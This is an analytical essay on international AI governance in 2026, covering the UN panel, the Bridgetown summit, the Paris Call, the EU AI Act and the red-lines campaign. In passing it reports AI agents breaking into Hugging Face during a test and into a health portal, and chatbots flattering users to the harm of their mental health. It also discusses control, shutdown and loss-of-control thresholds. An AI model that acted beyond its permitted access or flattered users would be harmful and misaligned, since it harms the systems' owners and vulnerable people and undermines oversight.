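The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They released a preliminary report at the start of July 2026 and presented it at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in length or difficulty every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. It documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. It also argued that the divide between countries comes from unequal influence over how AI develops as well as unequal access to it.

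The report's main argument is that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. This seems to favour early action, but Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend any because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. They were probably right to protect a new body in this way, although this lets governments welcome the report without changing anything.

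The Dialogue was the first international meeting on AI to give all 193 member states a seat. Companies, academics and campaigners also attended. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. He set out four priorities, which IISD, a sustainable-development institute, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The UN had gathered more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

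Tanner and colleagues describe a later discussion where participants were mildly positive about Geneva. Several saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance. Others found the talk abstract and could not see where it would lead.

Four days after the Dialogue closed, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. The panel responded on 21 September by warning that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement*, which Aguirre (2026) wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. In November the panel published a brief on capacity-building, which found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. The brief encouraged countries to test AI systems in their own languages.

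### The Bridgetown proposal

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Gill counted 135 leaders who had raised concerns about AI at that September's General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Ministers from Norway and Finland, which lead a separate call to control frontier models, were due to attend, along with a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts.

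At the close, Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports his deadline of one year. The UN's account, which allAfrica (2026) republished, gives six parts:

- safety measures that countries share
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards (protective measures on models) and standards
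- minimum requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models
- help for countries that could not otherwise carry out the rest.

Gill said of the proposal in advance, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", meaning that it would bind nobody. States would agree on principles and methods, and each would use them to build its own system for AI safety. In his opening speech, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), Guterres also ruled out a single model for every country and asked instead for comparable assessments and common terms. The proposed framework's name resembles that of the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that the American standards institute NIST published in 2023. A non-binding framework needs no ratification, and countries with very different laws can use it.

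Independent oversight fits this description poorly. Any country can adopt common terms for testing, but only a few have a frontier developer to oversee. If each state appoints its own overseers, the most important will be American and Chinese. If an international body appoints them, somebody has to give them access to the models and the power to insist on it, which would amount to regulation. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a developer can invite outside reviewers without a law requiring it, but the developer then also decides what they may publish.

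The proposal on incidents looks more achievable. Guterres wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them. If such a system had existed in 2026, it might have warned other governments about the agents that entered an Australian health portal and Hugging Face. But it would share a weakness with the nuclear notification convention, because the country whose company was at fault would usually have to make the first report.

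The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is mainly an appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest in poorer countries' AI capacity. Participants proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. Guterres wants a capacity-building fund with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the document lists no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

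Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was more specific. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" for the company's models. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale, which a buyer can demand without waiting for a treaty, though Barbados is a small customer with little bargaining power. Liability is probably the more useful demand, because the switch would only cut off models that Barbados had bought and would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from a server abroad.

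Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, intends to advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. But the successor will also have other priorities, and no government has promised to meet the deadline the successor will inherit.

### The Security Council

The Security Council has discussed AI since July 2023. It can take up military uses, which the panel and the Dialogue cannot, and it can make decisions that bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed it. Aguirre reports that they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

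The day after Bridgetown, Guterres took his framework to a Council debate on technology and conflict convened by Latvia. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He was also blunter about companies than he had been the day before. He argued that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* adds that he told technology companies to recognise that they might be legally responsible when their products contribute to breaches of international law.

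The replies were general. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's ambassador wanted AI in conflict to respect sovereignty and international law, and warned about its use by terrorists. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said that the foundations of international security, such as the UN Charter, were as relevant as ever, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. He did not reject new arrangements but gave no sign of wanting any. The more lasting step may be the creation of the Council's informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

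The United States and China can each veto a Security Council decision, so the Council cannot impose limits on either of them. It could, however, extend an agreement between them to all other states. It did something similar in 2004, when resolution 1540 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. An AI equivalent might require every state to investigate attacks that AI agents launch from its territory. That would need American and Chinese support, but it would not require either country to slow its AI development.

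### Why include countries that build no frontier models

The countries that had no part in building frontier models are often the least able to respond when one causes harm. Gill cited the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams trace intrusions and get systems running again. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them must have no team. If an AI agent got into a hospital network in one of these countries, there might be nobody to recognise the intrusion, let alone report it to the UN.

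This is a good argument for funding response teams and sending warnings to everyone, but a weaker one for having 193 governments write the rules for frontier developers. Most of them have no experience testing frontier models, and their submissions to the Dialogue suggest that many would rather discuss access to AI. That preference is reasonable, since a country without engineers or computing power cannot check whether a foreign model is safe in its own language. But a body responsible for both access and rules for developers could spend most of its time on access, where agreement is easier because no powerful company has to give anything up.

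Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion in which one participant saw the UN as an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new rules. The UN's present powers suit that role better than the role of inspector.

### The record of the climate panel

The nearest precedent for the AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Its scientists also review existing research without prescribing policy. The main difference is that government delegates must agree on every sentence of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which the scientists draft. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the science in the full report.

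This procedure is slow, and it gives governments a chance to remove findings that embarrass them. In April 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income, because these could have influenced negotiations over who should cut emissions most. But a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dispute its findings afterwards. The AI panel's founding resolution contains no such step. Bengio and Ressa can therefore publish faster and more freely, but no government has approved their findings.

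The IPCC's reports have influenced climate treaties. The first, in 1990, informed the climate convention that states adopted in 1992. The second, in 1995, found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and two years later states agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries. The fifth, completed in 2014, supplied much of the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement of 2015. Public pressure and diplomacy also mattered, and it is hard to say how much each report contributed, but negotiators could start from findings their own governments had accepted.

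Even so, the world emitted over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 1990. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. Governments mostly accepted the science, but free riding limited emissions cuts. An AI panel would face the same problem even if its evidence were perfect.

The AI panel also has more difficulty getting evidence than climate scientists do. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but many of the most important facts about a frontier model are held by the company that built it. The panel can describe published research well, but it cannot reliably tell governments what an unreleased model can do.

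Full IPCC reports have come between five and a little over eight years apart, a cycle that would be too slow for describing what AI can do. OpenAI went from its first High rating in cybersecurity to its first Critical rating in seven months. Even the AI panel's annual schedule is slow by this standard, since ten months separate its July report from the next Dialogue. If the abilities of agents kept doubling every four to seven months, the rate the panel estimated, they would grow roughly three- to sixfold in that time.

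To move faster, the panel can publish thematic briefs whenever it needs to and update the Assembly twice a year. It took about ten weeks to comment publicly on the Hugging Face attack. The International AI Safety Report, a separate review that Bengio also chairs, added two short updates in late 2025 because yearly publication was too slow. None of this is fast enough for an emergency, when a government needs to hear from the developer within hours.

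Annual reports can still be useful for questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether a type of test predicts real harm or whether countries are becoming better prepared. Similarly, if states negotiating Guterres's framework spend a year agreeing on the score at which a model becomes dangerous, that score may be out of date when they finish. An agreement on who tests a model, what the testers must disclose and whom they should warn would last longer, because it would also apply to models that nobody has built yet.

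### China's organisation and the American objection

China is building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, when he warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), and Brazil, Serbia and Cuba (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Fudan University (2026) lists seven more that signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, bringing the total to at least 36. Agreements of this kind usually take effect only after enough signatories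 ratify them.

Formally, the organisation complements the UN. The agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Guterres attended the signing. It could also be useful if it gave poorer countries training and computing power. But Tanner and colleagues report that participants in their discussion noted the absence of Western members and thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. The participants also pointed out that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models, which anyone can download, than through diplomacy.

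The Shanghai organisation competes with the UN mainly for the attention of developing countries. It also competes with American projects such as Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that works on supply chains for chips and AI. Some countries have avoided choosing, and Kazakhstan has joined both. The organisation has no authority over American developers and the United States is not a member, which limits what it can do about the risks that follow from passed thresholds. China's membership could matter more if the organisation began to test Chinese models and share the results, but its stated emphasis is on development and access.

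The American government objects to any UN-led governance. At the General Assembly in September, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He promised to encourage the technology and protect American leadership in it. When the Assembly had appointed the scientific panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries had voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. A month earlier, Trump had ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC.

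This position has a serious argument behind it. In a body where every state has one vote, countries that build no frontier models, along with America's rivals, could write rules whose costs fall mostly on American companies. Voluntary standards can also become law when national parliaments copy them. But the argument applies much better to a world regulator than to a panel that may not make recommendations, or to a framework that states can adapt as they like. It is unclear whether the framework can work without the United States, since most of the leading developers are American.

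The proposed framework might work in part. American officials have kept attending meetings, with a White House adviser at the Geneva Dialogue and a senior diplomat due at Bridgetown. Companies can also use a common test or publish incidents in a common format without their government's signature, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for much the same thing in September. If companies adopted such methods voluntarily, governments everywhere could compare the results. Independent oversight would still depend on the companies' consent, which they could withdraw when it became inconvenient.

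## The Paris Call: shared testing and conditions for market access

Two weeks before the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France obtained promises from companies as well as governments. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which they signed on 9 November 2026, covers testing of frontier models, warnings about serious incidents and responsibility for harm. It is soft law, so a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty. Macron also wants a European regulation that other countries would copy. If enough of them did, companies could have to follow safety rules to sell AI in those markets.

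### Who owes what

The text appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, and in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which also lists the signatories. Governments and developers take on different duties:

| Subject | Who owes it | The promise | The limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers | A shared framework for testing models and managing their risks | They still have to write it |
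| Publication | All signatories | Test results in a standard format, and a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" results |
| Independent testing | Developers | Support for qualified outside evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers | Mechanisms that can stop a model, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
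| Early warning | Governments, researchers and developers | Timely information about serious incidents | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | Secure, confidential channels and no retaliation | Only governments that signed owe this |
| Liability | Governments | Laws that settle who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders | They only "recognize the need" for these |

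The Call sets no deadline for any of this. The French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The shutdown promise is probably the most useful, because it covers models that nobody has released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and both companies have signed the Call. But developers only have to possess a shutdown mechanism. The Call does not specify when they must use it or how quickly it must work, and it does not cover copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. This is a large gap for signatories such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some models for anyone to run. The developers acknowledge that users can remove the safeguards from such models, but they make no specific promise about it.

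The limit in the table weakens the promise on independent testing, and so does the requirement that support be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already admits outside reviewers can carry on as before, and one that admits nobody can argue that access would be disproportionate.

Elsewhere, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. What this requires depends on the country, despite the much firmer wording. A company that sells in the European Union must already meet binding standards. The American government has mostly let companies regulate themselves, so the same commitment would require little of OpenAI for an unreleased model in California.

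The whistleblower clause has a similar problem. Suppose an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco learns that her managers have ignored a dangerous test result. She could report this to an official in London, but the British government can't stop an American employer from firing her. The United States did not sign, so she would have to rely on California law, which protects some safety staff.

Under the Call, governments accept only that their laws should make responsibility clear. This would not give Barbados the right to payment from developers that its prime minister wanted. One stated purpose is to give AI companies "legal certainty", and a law that capped their liability would do that just as well as one that made them pay.

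### Six signatures, then nine

Six countries had signed at launch: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported this list in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, citing the Élysée. The Dutch government's list, published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and dates all nine signatures to 9 November. Leaders from these three countries took part in the meeting, so they may have signed after the Élysée drew up its list.

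The number of companies also varies by source. The Dutch list has nine: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives ten, adding the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Call remains open to others.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc. dpa-AFX also reported that the list of participants included no EU representative, although the EU sets common rules for its members in many of these areas.

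The French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to an international response, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments of 2024. The Seoul commitments were also firmer in one way, because they included a promise to stay below thresholds for intolerable risk, which the Paris Call does not repeat. The Call does add the shutdown mechanisms, the public repository and duties for governments in the same document.

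The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit, objected that the Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc's article also points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Both points are correct. The best defence is that the Call is only a beginning, and Macron had already described the work in Paris as the start of regulation for frontier AI in an interview with the newspaper *Les Echos*. Parliaments would have had to pass a text that included fines, and some of the companies might have stayed away. Whether this defence holds depends on what governments do next.

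### The institutes that would do the testing

For the common framework, the signatories look to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies. Governments agreed at Seoul in May 2024 to form the network, and the UK government announced that members would share information about models' abilities and risks and monitor safety incidents. The network first met that November in San Francisco. Its ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

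The network was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members adopted the present name in December 2025, after the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names. The new name is a fair description, since the network compares ways of measuring models and has no power to approve or forbid them.

In the network's first joint exercise, in 2024, several institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, false statements and performance in different languages. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the score. In the second exercise, they tested the safety of two models in ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. AI systems graded the answers, but people had to check the grades. A third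 exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

These findings are modest, but they matter for any treaty that sets a threshold, because two institutes could test the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it passed. Until the institutes agree on a method, a government whose model fails can blame the test.

Anyone could download the models used in the first two exercises, so the institutes didn't need permission to test them. An unreleased frontier model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer decides who may test it, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have now promised to support outside evaluators, but on terms that leave these decisions to the companies.

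Some governments are trying to build on the network's work. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of his country's institute at the Paris meeting, Libnanews reports. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also wanted closer cooperation on testing but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Three days later, Britain and Norway said in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* that they would explore sharing best practices in testing. This could help Norway, which was not a founding member of the network, learn from a more experienced institute, but the statement gives neither country any new right to see a model.

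### The call by Norway and Finland

Seven weeks before Paris, a group of governments had asked for more in a joint statement launched on 21 September by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

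The last of these functions is new and promising. OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity three weeks earlier, and other governments learned of it from a company announcement. Under a convening rule, that rating could have obliged them to meet and decide whether to act. The leading powers might tolerate such a rule because a duty to meet restricts nobody. But the statement does not specify which thresholds count, and it creates no agency or testing regime, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

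Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb also favoured such a body within the UN, but left its form open so that distrust of the UN would not defeat the proposal. He hoped that the United States and China would eventually join. The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause.

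Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed at launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the initial signatories.

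Five of the six countries that first signed in Paris, all but France, had already signed the Nordic statement. Macron's main achievement was therefore to add the companies, and the commitment to testing seems to have been weakened to get their signatures. The Nordic statement calls for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", whereas in Paris the developers agreed to support outside testing where appropriate.

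AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks global agreements of either kind are a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that they take years to negotiate while companies carry on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing European law and the laws against hacking. He expected the irresponsible behaviour to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. He is right that using existing law is quicker, at least where a government is willing to enforce it.

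### Europe's power to keep a model off the market

In his *Les Echos* interview, Macron said that companies would accept the principle of an audit and a certificate before their models reached children. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that he promised a European regulation and wanted to push "the Americans, the Canadians, and the others" to do the same. A compulsory certificate would make market access conditional, because a company that refused the audit could not sell to children. Macron could extend the same approach to the principles of the Paris Call.

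The EU's AI Act already works partly this way. It applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A model falls into this category by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These duties began in August 2025.

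Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a problem, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Paris Call lets a developer decide that outside testing is not appropriate, whereas under the Act the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing it access to a model. Spielkamp's fines in the billions are possible in principle, since 3% of a turnover of about 33 billion euros is a billion.

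Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers, but its record with a similar law suggests that it will be slow. It opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of 120 million euros, two years later. The United States responded the same month. The US trade representative threatened to restrict European companies over the EU's digital rules and named Mistral as a possible target, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the act, from entering the country. A large fine on OpenAI or Google could start a wider trade dispute, and the Commission will have this in mind.

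Market access can still give regulators strong leverage. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, added privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service within about a month. Safety testing also has an advantage over many other product rules, because the results of a test done for Europe also apply to the same model sold in Texas. A carmaker, by contrast, can limit a required part to the cars it sells in Europe.

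This approach is weak because a developer can choose not to release a model in the markets that set the conditions. Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold a new model from the EU because of uncertainty about the rules. If developers withhold their best models, European companies lose a tool that their competitors have, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can still attack a hospital in Lyon. A rule about what a company sells also might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test.

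European leaders know how much they depend on others for technology. At a summit in Paris on 2 December, von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. At the same summit, eight European industrial companies, including Mistral and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, promised to speed up AI development. If they succeed, Europe would lose less by refusing an unsafe American model, but it would also have joined the race to develop AI.

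### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful treaty to use market access in this way is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. This layer shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy it. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. States adopted the protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs had caused the loss. Its first version required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

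The negotiators had to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The treaty would take effect once at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A year after that, members were to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. In 1990 they agreed to stop exports to non-members as well. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and would lose more of them with each new member. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

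Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply. China and India, which expected to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people, also wanted help with the cost of changing over. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay for this. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

The members can also tighten the limits without a new round of ratification. A two-thirds majority can speed up the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the change binds everyone. Rich countries agreed in 1990 to end their use of CFCs by 2000, and two years later they moved the date to 1996.

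Every UN member has since ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040. There has been some cheating. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again. As with the nuclear accidents, instruments in other countries had detected the unreported emissions.

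### Which of these conditions AI meets

AI partly meets the first condition, which is harm that people can already see. The break-ins of 2026 are public and the companies admit them, but the damage was limited. Most evidence of worse dangers comes from developers' own tests. The ozone treaty shows that states can act before the science is complete, but its negotiators had measurements that no company controlled.

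Substitutes are a much harder problem for frontier models than they were for CFCs. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas was inside. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could supply alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them, so it could hope to profit from the ban. With a frontier model, the dangerous ability is often the one customers pay for. A model that finds unknown flaws in a browser is valuable to both the company that repairs the browser and the criminal who attacks it, and no safer product can help the company find flaws without also being able to help the criminal. Armed forces and spy agencies may want a model because of its dangerous uses.

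Dangerous practices are easier to replace than dangerous abilities. A developer can run a hacking test on computers with no internet access, or limit its most powerful cyber tools to vetted customers. Each step delays the developer or reduces its sales, but leaves most of the product intact. The Montreal method therefore works much better for rules on testing, reporting and shutdown than for limits on model capability.

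If a group of countries bans a model because its developer refused an audit, customers outside the group can keep buying it. Customers inside can instead download an open Chinese model that may have had no audit at all. Customs officers could enforce a CFC ban by stopping shipments of refrigerators, but they cannot stop a download. A ban on a model would work best against large businesses, which have lawyers and need reliable service, and worst against criminals.

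Whether a few states could enforce the terms depends on which states they are. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If the Paris Call had a two-thirds rule like the Montreal Protocol's, based on that computing power, it would not take effect even if every other country signed. In 1987 the United States was both a leading producer of CFCs and a leading advocate of controls, but no country with a comparable share of AI has become a leading advocate of controlling it.

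Some smaller countries have power over supply instead. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japan produces other equipment and materials that chipmakers need. Both countries signed the Paris Call and could, in theory, refuse to supply chipmakers whose customers ignore its principles.

In practice they are moving closer to the United States. On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, Japan and Britain joined the United States and seven other countries in signing an American-led declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. The declaration is meant to protect supplies and reduce dependence on outsiders, and its reported aims do not include safety tests. These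 countries could form a club with real power over trade in AI, but they would need American consent to use that power for safety and could hardly use it against American companies.

A fund matters less for AI than it did for ozone, at least at first. China and India had to give up a cheap technology they were about to use on a huge scale, whereas most poor countries build no frontier models and so have nothing to stop. Money would help these countries test models and respond to attacks, but it would do little to restrain AI development.

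Adjustable targets would suit AI well. The EU has a version of this, since the Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law. The Paris signatories have no targets to adjust yet, but they could agree on how the institutes' network would update a common test every few months.

If the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada all required the same independent test, a developer could pass it once and sell in all four markets. OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted outside testing in principle, and might prefer a rule that also applied to Google and Meta. To cover accidents like the one in July, the condition would have to apply to the company and not only to the model on sale. A developer that wanted to sell anything in these markets would need working shutdown mechanisms for its internal models and would have to report any that escaped. The ozone negotiators considered a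 similar rule, a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and in 1993 the treaty's members decided that it was not feasible. They would have had to trace the methods of thousands of factories. There are few enough frontier developers that inspectors could visit them all, if the developers' governments agreed.

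## The call for international red lines

On 22 September 2025, a group of scientists, former politicians and campaigners asked governments for outright prohibitions in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges states to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but they had not done so by early December 2026. The Paris Call and the Bridgetown proposal, which came more than a year after the *Global Call*, do not forbid any particular kind of AI.

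### The signatories and their deadline

Two nonprofits, CeSIA and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 200 people and 50 organisations had signed at launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. By the summer of 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed. The signatories include the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, several prominent Chinese researchers, and Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who co-chair the UN's scientific panel. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed, but their companies did not. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

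The organisers also suggested a timetable. States could endorse a first set of red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026 and define them more fully at the UN's Geneva Dialogue in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them. The timetable is much more modest than the Call's main demand, because its last step only starts talks that might produce a treaty.

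Governments have fallen behind even this timetable. Guterres raised red lines in Geneva, but the meeting produced no negotiated text. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines' as nations compete*, 2026). The statement by Norway and Finland two weeks later specified no thresholds. By early December neither the Assembly nor any group of ministers appeared to have opened negotiations on a ban.

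The campaign has held six workshops in five countries. Its organisers report that the same six concerns came up independently each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the workshops had the same organisers. It is also much easier to agree that "loss of control" is unacceptable than to agree on what counts as loss of control.

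### Why the Call has no definitive list

The campaign does not endorse any specific red line. Its organisers argue that definitions have to come from talks between scientists and diplomats. They probably had a tactical reason too, since each red line they listed would have lost them some signatories. The disadvantage is that a government can welcome the Call without giving anything up.

Some of the red lines suggested as examples concern how people use AI, such as for mass surveillance, social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour), generating images of child abuse, and manipulating large populations. Others concern what AI systems themselves do or can do, such as helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, copying themselves without permission, or continuing to run after people have lost control of them.

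Small differences in wording could determine whether these bans have any effect. One example is a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI's Astra might well have that ability, but OpenAI could argue that the protections it added made the release controlled.

The organisers also cite company thresholds as red lines already in use. They quote OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself judges what is adequate, as it did with Astra, so the promise only sets a condition for continuing development.

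A few prohibitions are already in force. The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring and some kinds of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Call also cites a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021.

### A ban on a use: nuclear launch

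A ban on a use forbids people to deploy an AI for a particular purpose, even if the AI is capable of it. The best-known example is the Biden–Xi principle that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

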